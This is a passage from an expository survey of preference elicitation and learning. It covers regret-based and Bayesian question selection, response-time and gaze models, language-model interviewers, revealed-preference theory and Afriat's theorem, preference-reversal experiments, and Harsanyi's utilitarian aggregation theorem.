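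Regret is a difference in utility, so it requires a common scale for all the functions, and the client's answers cannot show which scale is right. In the example, every function gives 0 to an option with the attributes (0, 0) and 1 to an option with (1, 1). If each function instead gave 0 to the worst of the three options and 1 to the best, the recommendation after the answer Y would change to Y. Z's maximum regret would be 1, because Z is the worst of the three at w = 0.5, and Y's would be 0.43.

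The guarantee also assumes that the client makes no mistakes. If w is really 0.6 but the client answers Y by accident, the method excludes the true value and recommends Z, with a regret of 0.20 instead of at most 0.05. Some methods tolerate errors. Bertsimas and O'Hair proposed one in 2013 that lets the program treat a limited number of past answers as reversed, according to *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026), which assumes error-free answers.

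### Bayesian elicitation

The Bayesian approach gives each possible utility function a probability. The probabilities before any answers are the *prior*. After each answer, the method multiplies each function's probability by the chance that a person with that function would have given that answer. The results, rescaled to add up to 1, are the *posterior*. An answer that would be surprising from a person with a given function makes that function less likely but does not exclude it.

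Suppose that all values of w are equally likely at first, and that the client gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The average w is 0.5, so X and Y each have an expected utility of 0.55 and Z has 0.50. If the client answers X to "X or Y?", the probability that w is above 0.5 rises to 90%, the average w becomes 0.7, and X has an expected utility of 0.69. If the client answers Y, the average becomes 0.3, and Z is best with 0.66. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected utility after the question is 0.675. The question's *expected value of information* is therefore 0.675 − 0.55 = 0.125.

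Because the answer Y could be a mistake, the upper half of the range still has a probability of 10%. Two contrary answers to the same question would raise it to 90% if errors are independent. But people may repeat an answer they remember, so it is better to test the same point with a new question.

Another way to choose a question is by *expected information gain*, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the utility function. A question that divides the probability equally gives 1 bit of information if answers are always right, and 0.53 bits with a 10% error rate. An informative question may not help with the decision. For example, once the analyst is certain that w is above 0.5, learning whether it is above 0.75 cannot change the choice between X, Y and Z. Information gain is useful when the analyst will use the model for later decisions or needs a complete ranking.

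*Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to additive value functions like those in UTA. It starts with equal probabilities for all functions and uses the Bradley–Terry model for errors. The paper tests this against a method that removes conflicting answers, then draws functions at random from those that fit the rest. Simulated clients supplied between 20 and 80 comparisons on eight real datasets. When all the answers were right, the Bayesian method agreed slightly less well with the client's true order than the other method did on seven of the eight datasets. When 30% were wrong, it agreed better on all eight, and the largest gap in agreement was 0.86 against 0.80.

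The slight disadvantage may be partly due to the scale. Utilities in this model lie between 0 and 1, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives even the best possible alternative only a 73% chance of being chosen over the worst. Reliable answers therefore count as weak evidence. An analyst who knows a client is careful should use a formula that assumes less noise.

The first questions are the hardest to choose, because the program has little basis for judging which would be informative. Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli (2025), in *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains*, cite benchmarks in which random questions beat well-known selection strategies when there were few answers. They begin with a provisional order from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of features that varies most across the data, and then correct it with answers from a simulated, error-prone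 judge. On datasets about creditworthiness, careers and social status, this worked better than starting without a provisional order. The main direction of variation is a sensible first guess in such data because many features rise and fall together with advantage, but for wines it might only separate red from white.

### Planning several questions ahead

Choosing the best single question each time can be shortsighted, because a question may be useful mainly for the follow-up it makes possible. Considering every sequence of questions is impractical, since 10 alternatives form 45 pairs, which gives 1,980 ordered ways to choose just the first two questions.

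Wang and colleagues choose questions with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a technique also used in the Go program AlphaGo. Before each question, the program simulates possible sequences of questions and answers, spends more simulations on the promising ones, then asks the first question of the best branch. They tested it on 640 simulated interviews of two to eight questions, with six to ten alternatives and two to five criteria. The posterior variance, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the value function, was lower than with random questions in 588 interviews and lower than with the best one-step rule in 466.

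The tree search is designed to reduce this variance, while the one-step rule is designed to reduce uncertainty about the order of pairs. The tree search still did better on the rule's own measure in 408 of the 640 interviews. However, a version of the rule that looked two questions ahead did slightly worse than the original on both measures, so looking ahead does not always help. All the measures track the uncertainty of the program's estimates, not their accuracy, and the clients were simulated.

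### Response times and gaze

A program can also learn more from each answer by recording how long the person took to give it. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model in psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the two options. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that the evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed proportional to the difference in utility d. Large differences should therefore produce quick answers.

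*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a version that reduces to the Bradley–Terry model if one ignores the times. With suitable units, the better option wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−2d)),

and the average time is (2P − 1)/d. If d is 3, the person chooses the better option 99.8% of the time and takes 0.33 units of time on average. If d is 6, the figures are over 99.99% and 0.17. Choice frequencies barely distinguish the two cases, but the time halves.

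Whitfill and Slocum's objection to choice frequencies also applies to response times, which show how easy a comparison is but not necessarily how much it matters.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate the average utility of people who disagree, when the data do not show who made which choice. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1.5 and 40% prefer B by 3. About 57% of choices favour A, although the average difference favours B by 0.3. Choices of B take about half as long, which suggests a stronger preference. But people who are naturally quick would also seem to have strong preferences, so the estimate requires some way to separate natural speed from strength of preference.

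*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that many experiments record time stamps even when nobody planned to analyse them. These times also include time spent reading or distracted.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, tested the idea on 30 students, who each made 30 comparisons between 10 real mobile phone contracts. The contracts differed in six attributes, such as the monthly fee and the data allowance, and an eye tracker recorded how long the students looked at each one. The researchers fitted a value function to part of each student's data and used it to predict the comparisons they had set aside. Using choices alone, they predicted about 71% correctly. The best model that also used response times and gaze predicted 82%.

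All three models that combined both signals did well, so the gain does not depend on picking the best one. The results of models that used only one of the signals depended on the assumed distribution of times, and one of these models did slightly worse than choices alone. The treatment of gaze is also questionable. Jiang and colleagues treat a long look at an attribute as a sign that it is important, but their formula predicts the longest looks at attributes on which two contracts differ least in value. It would therefore predict long looks at an attribute the student does not care about, because that attribute never makes a difference in value.

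### Language models as interviewers

Language models can ask questions in ordinary language and use answers that do not fit a fixed format. The simplest design leaves the whole interview to the model, as in a baseline from *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026). Under its prompt, the model must ask one question per turn, offer a few levels to choose from, such as a scale from 1 to 5, and finally write a profile for another assistant, leaving out anything on which the user has no strong preference. The second assistant therefore cannot tell whether a missing entry means the user does not mind or was never asked.

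A model may also tend to ask certain kinds of questions. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) studies this in a simulation that leaves out the wording of questions and answers, to isolate how a model's judgment of what is worth knowing affects the sequence of questions.

Other designs calculate which question to ask and use the language model for the wording. *GUIDE* (2026) scores several types of question by expected information gain, and the model writes out only the highest-scoring one, which saves computation. One type is meant to uncover rules that weights cannot express, such as a refusal to consider any ground-floor flat. Users can also state preferences in their own words, and the system converts each statement into a probability for every candidate utility function. This conversion is the weak point, because a statement like "I'd rather not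 live too far out" doesn't specify how much more rent the user would pay for a shorter commute. If the system reads the statement too strongly, it chooses later questions using an overconfident estimate of the user's preferences.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives the language model a larger role. With one prompt, the model receives several complete preference profiles with their probabilities and must choose the single most useful question. With another, it receives separate preferences, each with its own probability. Ten separate preferences allow 1,024 combinations, far more than a short list of profiles can cover, but treating them as independent ignores that some tend to go together.

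*VISTA* (2026) chooses survey questions by how much they should reveal about the particular answers it has to predict, so it can skip questions about other aspects of a person's values. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the person, samples 64 possible versions of the person from that estimate, and uses them to score every remaining question. It stops when the best remaining score falls below a fixed fraction of the best score at the start. The survey is therefore shorter for people whose first answers settle most of the predictions.

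## Whether choices and answers reveal a preference

Choosing good questions helps only if the answers express a preference the person would have had without being asked. Methods that learn from behaviour, such as purchases or clicks, make a similar assumption. Economists have examined this assumption most closely for purchases, and psychologists for answers to questions.

### Revealed preference

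In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer behaviour without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to define preference in terms of choice. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, the purchase *reveals* a preference for the first. Data can then refute the theory, because a shopper with consistent preferences would not also reveal a preference for the second bundle over the first.

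Suppose apples cost €1 and pears €2, and a shopper spends €5 on one apple and two pears. Two apples and one pear would have cost only €4. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends €5 on two apples and one pear, although last week's bundle would now cost €4. Each time, the shopper could have bought the other bundle and an extra piece of fruit. If more fruit is always better, the first purchase implies that the shopper prefers one apple and two pears to two apples and one pear, and the second implies the reverse. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit is consistent with both purchases.

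This shopper violates the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which forbids such contradictions between two choices. More purchases can also produce longer cycles, in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is revealed preferred to the first.

### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed that only such cycles can make a shopper's purchases inconsistent with maximising a utility function. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives a modern statement and proof. Let xᵗ be the bundle that a shopper buys at prices pᵗ. This bundle is revealed preferred to any bundle that would have cost no more at those prices, and strictly revealed preferred to any that would have cost less. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* forbids any chain of purchases in which each is revealed preferred to the next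 and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

According to Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom exactly when some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase the best the shopper could afford. (With a concave function, an extra apple never adds more utility than the one before it if nothing else changes.) The function must be strictly increasing because otherwise one that gives every bundle the same utility would fit any purchases.

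One direction of the proof is short. Along a forbidden chain, utility could never rise from one bundle to the next, yet the last bundle would need more utility than the first. For the other direction, Afriat showed that if there is no such chain, one can find a number uᵗ and a positive number λᵗ for each purchase such that

uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ · (xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of purchases s and t.

Here uᵗ is the utility of the bundle bought, and λᵗ is roughly the utility of an extra euro at the time. The expression on the right is an upper limit on the utility of xˢ, based on how much more it would have cost than xᵗ. The utility of any bundle x is then the lowest of these limits:

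U(x) = minₜ [uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ · (x − xᵗ)].

Suppose the shopper had instead bought three apples and one pear in the first week, and one apple and three pears in the second. Each bundle costs €5 in the week it was bought and €7 in the other, so neither purchase reveals a preference between the two bundles. With every u equal to 0 and every λ equal to 1, the utility of a apples and b pears is the smaller of a + 2b − 5 and 2a + b − 5. Both purchases are then optimal, each with a utility of 0.

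But many other functions fit both purchases. Adding 1 to the second expression gives one that ranks the second bundle above the first, while adding 1 to the first expression instead reverses that order. No finite set of purchases can show that utility is not concave, because whenever an increasing function fits the data, a concave one does too.

Real shoppers often violate the axiom slightly. Afriat's *cost-efficiency index* measures the violation by the share of each budget that an analyst can count before a contradiction appears. In the first example, the rejected bundles cost €4 out of €5, so the index is 0.8. Such measures are more useful for judging the fit than for choosing a utility function. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) finds that minimising the standard loss functions usually does not yield a best-fitting utility function, though an analyst can still make some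 robust comparisons.

Passing the test may also be weak evidence of a preference. Suppose someone with €5 to spend picks a point at random on each week's budget line. The two choices contradict each other only if each was also affordable in the other week. Each choice has a one in three chance of that, so the random shopper passes eight times out of nine. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, developed a measure that accounts for how easy the test is to pass, and found that using it can radically change the conclusion about the theory.

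Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a consumer who passes a rationality test based on ten shopping trips with a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. They prove that, with enough purchases at randomly drawn prices, the test will detect any consumer whose behaviour is far from rational, provided that demand changes smoothly with prices. Calculating how many purchases are enough requires knowing how sharply demand can change, which is hard to establish in practice.

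### Learning to predict from choices

A utility function that explains every past purchase may still predict the next one badly. In 2006 Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra asked how many purchases a program needs before its predictions for new prices are probably accurate. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) reports that no finite number is enough if the program assumes only that utility is increasing and concave. These are the properties that Afriat's theorem provides, and they leave too many functions possible.

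Beigman and Vohra also showed that learning becomes possible if demand cannot change too abruptly. In Gauthier and colleagues' version of the result, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of purchases sufficient for learning by about 2^(ℓ + 3), where ℓ is the number of goods. This factor is 32 for two goods and more than 8,000 for ten.

Stronger assumptions greatly reduce the number of purchases needed. If utility is a weighted sum of the quantities, Balcan and colleagues prove that the required number is proportional to the number of goods divided by the permitted error rate, so halving the error rate only doubles the number of purchases. If someone always wants goods in fixed proportions, such as two spoons of sugar to each cup of tea, a single purchase can reveal the proportions. But the program's accuracy then depends heavily on the assumed form, and if that form is wrong,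 the program can make mistakes with high confidence.

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, study choices between two alternatives and assume less about the form of the preferences. They prove that the estimates approach the person's true preference as the number of choices grows, under three main conditions:

- The alternatives in the experiment eventually come close to every possible alternative, and the experimenter observes a choice between every two that appear.
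- Preferences are *locally strict*. If x is at least as good as y, there are alternatives arbitrarily close to x and y for which the preference is strict. This excludes a person who is indifferent across a whole region.
- The set of preferences under consideration is closed, so that a sequence of permitted preferences can't converge to one that is not permitted.

Their example shows what goes wrong without the last condition. A person choosing between amounts from 0 to 1 always prefers the larger, and the experimenter asks about many amounts but never about exactly 0. Every answer fits a utility function that falls steeply from 1 at zero to 0 at some amount smaller than any tested, then rises steadily back to 1. But this function makes zero one of the best outcomes. Asking about more positive amounts only moves the dip closer to zero.

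A version of the theorem covers people who make mistakes. The experimenter draws pairs at random and picks the permitted preference that contradicts the fewest choices. This works even if the experimenter doesn't know how often people err or on which pairs, as long as people choose the option they prefer more than half the time whenever they are not indifferent.

The premise that choices and answers reveal a preference is a claim about the person, and more data of the same kind cannot test it. If someone usually picks the more heavily advertised product, whatever they would rather have, their choices may still fit a utility function perfectly. With more data, the estimate would then converge to a ranking of products by how heavily they are advertised.

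### Beliefs, norms and menus

The shopper in the first example bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive. They may have taken a high price as a sign of freshness. If so, their preference for fresh fruit never changed, and the contradiction comes from ignoring their belief about price.

Hausman makes this a general objection to defining preference by choice. People choose between actions but often care about the consequences, so their choices depend on what they expect to happen. A diner who orders a heavy Malbec because the menu wrongly describes it as light does not reveal a preference for heavy wine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a choice between two pieces of candy, where belief hardly matters, with the choice of a university course, which depends on what the student thinks it will lead to. People also have preferences between things they can't choose, such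 as which lottery prize to win.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that a choice can depend on the other options available. For example, a dinner guest may politely take nothing when the fruit basket holds only one apple, but take the apple when there is also an orange. Similarly, a visitor who would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home may go home if the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

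Both people violate the weak axiom, but for different reasons. The visitor learns something about the friend from the offer of cocaine, and this change in belief explains the choice. Erna learns nothing from the orange, but its presence means the apple is no longer the last piece of fruit, so the norm against taking the last piece doesn't apply. An option can also matter because the person rejects it. For example, going hungry counts as fasting only if the person has food to refuse.

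An economist can reply by describing the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving an orange" are different outcomes, and Erna can consistently rank having nothing above the first and below the second. As in the Allais paradox, the economist then has to decide which differences count. That requires knowing what Erna cares about, and Samuelson's definition was meant to make such knowledge unnecessary.

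Another reply is that choices do not reveal mental states, but economists do not need them to. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that standard economics does not address mental processes, and Ken Binmore argues that preferences only summarise patterns of choice. Philosophers such as Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh defend a more limited version, in which economists often have good reasons to leave the causes of choice unspecified. For example, a supermarket forecasting pear sales at next month's prices can ignore why people buy pears.

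That defence is weaker if the causes are about to change. If the shopper learns that price has nothing to do with freshness, a forecast based on past purchases will fail, but one that separated belief from preference could have predicted the change. And someone who wants to give Erna what she would like needs to know that she wanted the apple. Under Savage's theory, one can infer beliefs and utilities together from choices, but only from far more choices than anyone has observed, and only if those choices satisfy his axioms.

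### Preference reversals

One way to avoid these difficulties is to ask people directly. Someone who prefers one of two options should express that preference whether they choose between the options or put a price on each.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with 261 male students in three experiments. The students chose between two bets and later priced each bet separately. One, called the *P bet*, offered a high probability of a modest prize. The other, the *$ bet*, offered a small chance of a large one. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give one of the pairs:

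| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 97% | $4.00 | $1.00 | $3.85 |
| $ bet | 31% | $16.00 | $1.50 | $3.93 |

Many students chose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students (73%) did this for every pair in which they chose the P bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet but pricing the P bet higher, was much rarer.

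Carelessness does not explain every case in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In an interview after one experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein questioned a student about two bets, each worth about 385 points on average. On three occasions he chose the safer bet, but he priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the pattern to how people price a bet. People start from the amount they could win and reduce it too little to account for the chance of losing. This inflates the price of a bet with a $16 prize much more than that of a bet with a $4 prize. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the probabilities.

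In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) report experiments they designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They considered, among other explanations, that the students might have had too little at stake, misunderstood the task or named high prices out of a habit of bargaining. They therefore offered some participants real money, using the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure for the prices.

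The reversals persisted when the bets were real. When participants chose the P bet, they still priced the $ bet higher 56% of the time with hypothetical bets and 70% of the time with real ones. The opposite reversal followed only 10% and 13% of choices of the $ bet. Participants also chose the P bet less often when the bets were real, so the main reversal made up a similar share of all choices in both groups, at 27% for hypothetical bets and 25% for real ones. The increase from 56% to 70% therefore does not show that money made people less consistent.

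In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in Las Vegas and found reversals for bets that on average lose money as well as those that on average make money.

Economists then looked for explanations that would preserve more of the standard theory. One was that people have real but cyclic preferences. Another was that the pricing procedure gives the wrong incentives to people who violate the independence axiom. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, tested such explanations by adding a sure amount of money to the comparison. Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet but prices the P bet at $3.50 and the $ bet at $6. The experimenter also asks them to choose between each bet and $4.50 for certain. If the prices are accurate and the preferences cyclic, they will take the $ bet over the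 $4.50 and the $4.50 over the P bet. If they have instead overpriced the $ bet, they will take the $4.50 over the $ bet, even though they priced it at $6.

Cycles accounted for only about a tenth of the reversals, while overpricing of the $ bet alone accounted for about two thirds. Tversky and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a failure of *procedure invariance*, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking give the same order. They attribute this failure to people giving more weight to an attribute when it is in the same units as the answer, so dollars count for more in a price than in a choice. This account also led them to a new reversal, in which people choose a smaller, sooner payment but put a higher price on a larger, later one.

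### Constructed preferences

Many psychologists concluded that people often have no preference until someone asks, and then construct one from considerations that depend on the question. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson developed this view in 1993. The philosopher Robert Nozick had made a similar point about reasons. He thought that deciding partly consists of giving reasons their weights, which are not fixed beforehand. On the psychologists' view, there was no fact about which of the two bets the student in the interview preferred, only facts about what he would choose and what price he would name.

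Alternatively, people may have a stable preference that each method of asking distorts. The distortion may be random or systematic, as when people choose differently between the same two health programmes depending on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or deaths.

Random error alone does not explain the reversals well. If people were nearly indifferent and their errors favoured neither bet, the two kinds of reversal should be about equally common, but Grether and Plott found one kind several times as often as the other. A more careful version of the idea lets preferences themselves vary from moment to moment. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* tests this version and finds that the reversals largely persist. People's choices and valuations were each quite regular, but the two tasks seemed to involve different mental processes. Collins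 and James (2015) likewise need both noisy choice and an effect of the response mode to explain the data.

In 2016 Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues separated the two causes using decision times and a ranking task. They concluded that reversals occur because people evaluate bets imprecisely, and that one kind is more common because people overprice long shots. When participants ranked the bets instead of pricing them, the overpricing disappeared and reversals became much rarer. This is encouraging for preference learning, which mostly uses comparisons and rankings, because it suggests that people can order bets more consistently when they don't have to put a price on them. That order may still not be the true one, since choices and rankings may share biases that prices lack.

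Experience also reduces reversals. In 1996 James Cox and David Grether had people price bets in repeated auctions, with real money and feedback after each round, and the usual reversals became much less common. Defenders of stable preferences take this as evidence that people discover what they want through practice. But an auction also shows bidders what other people will pay. If they move their own bids towards that price, their consistency may come from the market rather than from preferences they already had.

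Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the two bets closely in average value, so neither was clearly better. Nobody expects a person to choose a 97% chance of $4 over a 97% chance of $400, or to price it higher. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against a precise utility for every option, but weak evidence against a rough order in which people have settled preferences between many pairs of options but not all. Those who think preferences are constructed can accept such an order, since they do not claim that people invent every preference afresh. Researchers still disagree about how much of a particular answer comes from the person and how much from the question.

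### Preference learning and decision aiding

Preference learning usually treats the training data as the noisy output of a process that exists whether or not anyone studies it, and the goal is to recover enough of that process to predict new cases. Multiple criteria decision aiding instead treats a person's answers as steps in forming a preference. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe this as a constructive learning process rather than the discovery of an existing preference system.

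Not all operations researchers share this view. Hüllermeier and Słowiński distinguish decision aiding from the school of multiple criteria decision *making*, which assumes an ideally rational client and looks for the objectively best recommendation.

| | Preference learning | Multiple criteria decision aiding |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences | A population, with predictions for each member | One decision maker, or a well-defined group |
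| Contradictory answers | Noise to average out | Something to correct with the client or to represent explicitly |
| Amount of data | Often very large | As much as the client has patience for |
| Model | Flexible, with weak assumptions | Restricted and easy to explain, based on axioms |
| Sign of success | Accurate predictions on data kept out of training | The client understands and accepts the recommendation, and it survives small changes to the model |

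Hüllermeier and Słowiński argue that an experiment comparing the results of the two approaches would be meaningless because there is no objective truth against which to judge both. Decision aiding is also meant to change the client, and nobody can measure the client's progress.

This goes too far, because the two approaches make claims that researchers could test. An analyst could ask similar clients two different sets of questions about the same decision, or question the same client again a month later. If the recommendation depends heavily on the questions, a client's acceptance of it is weak evidence that it suits them. People may accept a recommendation partly because they have spent hours helping to produce it.

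Accuracy on held-out data has a corresponding weakness. A program trained on choices between bets may predict other choices well, and a second program trained on prices may predict other prices equally well, but the two could still rank the same bets in opposite orders. Neither test would reveal the conflict. To detect it, developers would have to test a program on answers to a kind of question it was not trained on.

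Held-out accuracy also measures only prediction. Hüllermeier and Słowiński point out that tomorrow's weather doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecast can be checked against it. A recommended therapy can't be checked this way, because the records show what a doctor prescribed and perhaps how well it worked, but not which therapy was right. A program that reproduces the doctors' decisions perfectly will also reproduce their biases. Since the usual score is an average, a program can also improve it by serving a large group slightly better and a small group much worse.

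Some researchers combine the traditions by fitting the interpretable models of decision aiding with the algorithms of machine learning. In one design that Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe, each alternative has a hidden utility U, and the probability that a person responds favourably to it is

1 / (1 + e^−γ(U − β)),

where β is the utility at which favourable and unfavourable responses are equally likely, and γ is the person's precision. If γ is 2, an alternative one unit above the threshold gets a favourable response 88% of the time.

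This formula assumes that preferences are stable, since U is fixed and only the response varies. It allows for random error but has no term for the effect of how the question is asked. If the responses come from a method that makes people overvalue long shots, the program will include the excess in its estimate of U. Fitting a separate distortion for each method would help, but this requires data from several methods, and the analyst would still have to decide which, if any, to treat as undistorted.

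## Individual utility and the utilitarian sum

Even if a person's answers reveal a stable utility function, the function may not measure how good each outcome is for that person. This matters to utilitarians, who add up the utilities of many people, and to developers of reward models, who combine many people's comparisons into one score.

### Pleasure, preference and welfare

Jeremy Bentham took utility to be pleasure and the absence of pain, while modern economists treat it only as an index of preference. Most utilitarians want to add up *welfare*, which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Pleasure, preference and welfare can differ. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger prefers donating to not donating, but may get less pleasure from it and may end up worse off.

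Economists moved from the first meaning to the second when they made preference the basic notion and derived utility from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the change began with Irving Fisher's criticisms in 1892, followed later by Pareto's. Hicks and Allen wanted to free economics from the psychology of pleasure altogether, but they still treated preferences as mental evaluations.

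As pleasure lost favour as a measure, utilitarian philosophers looked for another foundation for their ethics, and some now hold that only the satisfaction of preferences is valuable in itself. They usually count only certain preferences, such as those that would survive full information and careful thought, because few of them think that satisfying just any preference makes a life go better.

### Measuring experience again

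Economists ignored pleasure because they thought that nobody could measure it and that rational people would choose what they enjoy anyway. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) reject both reasons in *Back to Bentham*. They call the economists' concept of utility *decision utility* and Bentham's *experienced utility*. In their example, a man with severe amnesia has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Every morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility but very different experienced utilities.

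People with normal memories can make similar mistakes. In one experiment, 32 people twice held a hand in painfully cold water. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the long one, although it involved more pain in total.

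Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the *peak–end rule*, under which people judge a past episode by the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Among colonoscopy patients, later ratings of total pain had a correlation of 0.67 with this average but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure. A program trained on the choices in the cold-water experiment would score the long trial higher and would predict similar choices well.

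Kahneman and colleagues propose to calculate the total utility of an episode by adding up its utility from moment to moment. Their main axiom is that replacing one part of an experience with a better part always improves the whole, whatever comes before or after. The axiom applies to feelings. It would be false of activities, since a long walk is less pleasant after a morning of tennis, but the measurements of how the walk feels already include the tiredness. *Back to Kahneman* argues that it may be hard to find episodes that do not depend on other episodes and for which the measurements capture everything relevant. Kahneman and colleagues do not claim that only pleasure matters. They recommend their measure for cases in which a separate value judgment makes experience the right standard.

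### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Bentham told his readers to add up an act's good and bad effects on everyone. As Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out, he did not explain why they should add, when they could, for example, give extra weight to people who are badly off. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi offered a justification. His *aggregation theorem* has three premises:

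1. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The social ranking, which orders lotteries by how good they are overall, satisfies the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the social ranking puts them level. Economists call this condition *Pareto indifference*.

It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

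U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof for two people that needs little mathematics. Suppose a host gives Ann and Bob a bottle of wine each. Each person's utility runs from 0 for their least favourite bottle to 1 for their favourite. Let S(a, b) be the social utility when Ann gets a bottle with utility a for her and Bob gets one with utility b for him, and set S(0, 0) to 0. The host considers two coin tosses:

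- Heads leads to (a, b), and tails leads to (0, 0).
- Heads leads to (a, 0), and tails leads to (0, b).

In both, Ann has an even chance of a or 0, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. They are both indifferent, so the tosses have the same social utility. Since social utility is also an expected value, S(a, b)/2 = S(a, 0)/2 + S(0, b)/2, and therefore

S(a, b) = S(a, 0) + S(0, b).

Ann is indifferent between a bottle with utility a and a lottery that gives her favourite with probability a and her least favourite otherwise. If Bob gets his least favourite either way, he is indifferent too, so S(a, 0) = a × S(1, 0). By the same argument, S(0, b) = b × S(0, 1). Social utility is therefore a weighted sum of a and b, with weights S(1, 0) and S(0, 1).

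This proof assumes that the host can combine any bottle for Ann with any bottle for Bob. The theorem holds without that assumption, but the proof is harder and the weights may not be unique. Harsanyi's first proof was faulty, according to Coulhon and Mongin (1989). Pareto indifference also allows zero or negative weights. We can exclude them by also assuming that a lottery is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

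Each premise has critics. If a and b are equal, the first coin toss always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off, while the second always favours one of them. Someone who values equality may prefer the first toss, although neither Ann nor Bob does. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise. Suppose there is only one bottle, and giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

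The theorem also requires people to agree on probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that it does not extend to uncertainty, where people may hold different beliefs. If Ann is sure that it will rain tomorrow and Bob is sure that it won't, they may both want to bet their houses on it. A social ranking that respects unanimous preferences must then favour the bet, even though one of them will lose their house.

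### Whether it is a sum of welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept the mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism. The sum in the theorem is of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from preferences between lotteries, while utilitarians add up welfare. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their utilities add up to 4.47, but if one has 10 units and the other has none, the sum is 3.16. Society should then prefer the equal outcome, even though total welfare is 10 in both cases. That is *prioritarianism*, the view that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the person is.

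Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the theorem alone does not establish utilitarianism, but they argue that it is still important because it ties inequality to risk. In the example, the same square root that favours the equal outcome makes each person prefer 5 units of welfare for certain to a coin toss between 10 and 0. The premises lead to prioritarianism if this caution is right, and to utilitarianism if people should be neutral about risks to their welfare. But such neutrality is hard to believe, because it means that a coin toss to double one's welfare or lose all of it is as good as keeping what one has.

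Greaves defends Harsanyi in a different way, by arguing that the word "welfare" was never precise enough to fix a scale. Sen assumes that welfare already has a scale, which people can know by introspection and which utility may fail to match. Greaves argues that people may agree that one life is better than another without there being any fact about how much better, just as ordinary usage doesn't settle whether a box "twice the size" of another has twice the volume or twice the height. If so, Harsanyi was free to measure the differences by lotteries, because there was no existing scale for him to get wrong.

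This reply allows the view to be called utilitarianism, but makes it less distinctive. A prioritarian who measures welfare by years of life or by pleasure can accept the same social ranking while describing it differently. The choice of scale also needs to be justified, since the standard gamble and the time trade-off usually give different values for the same state of health.

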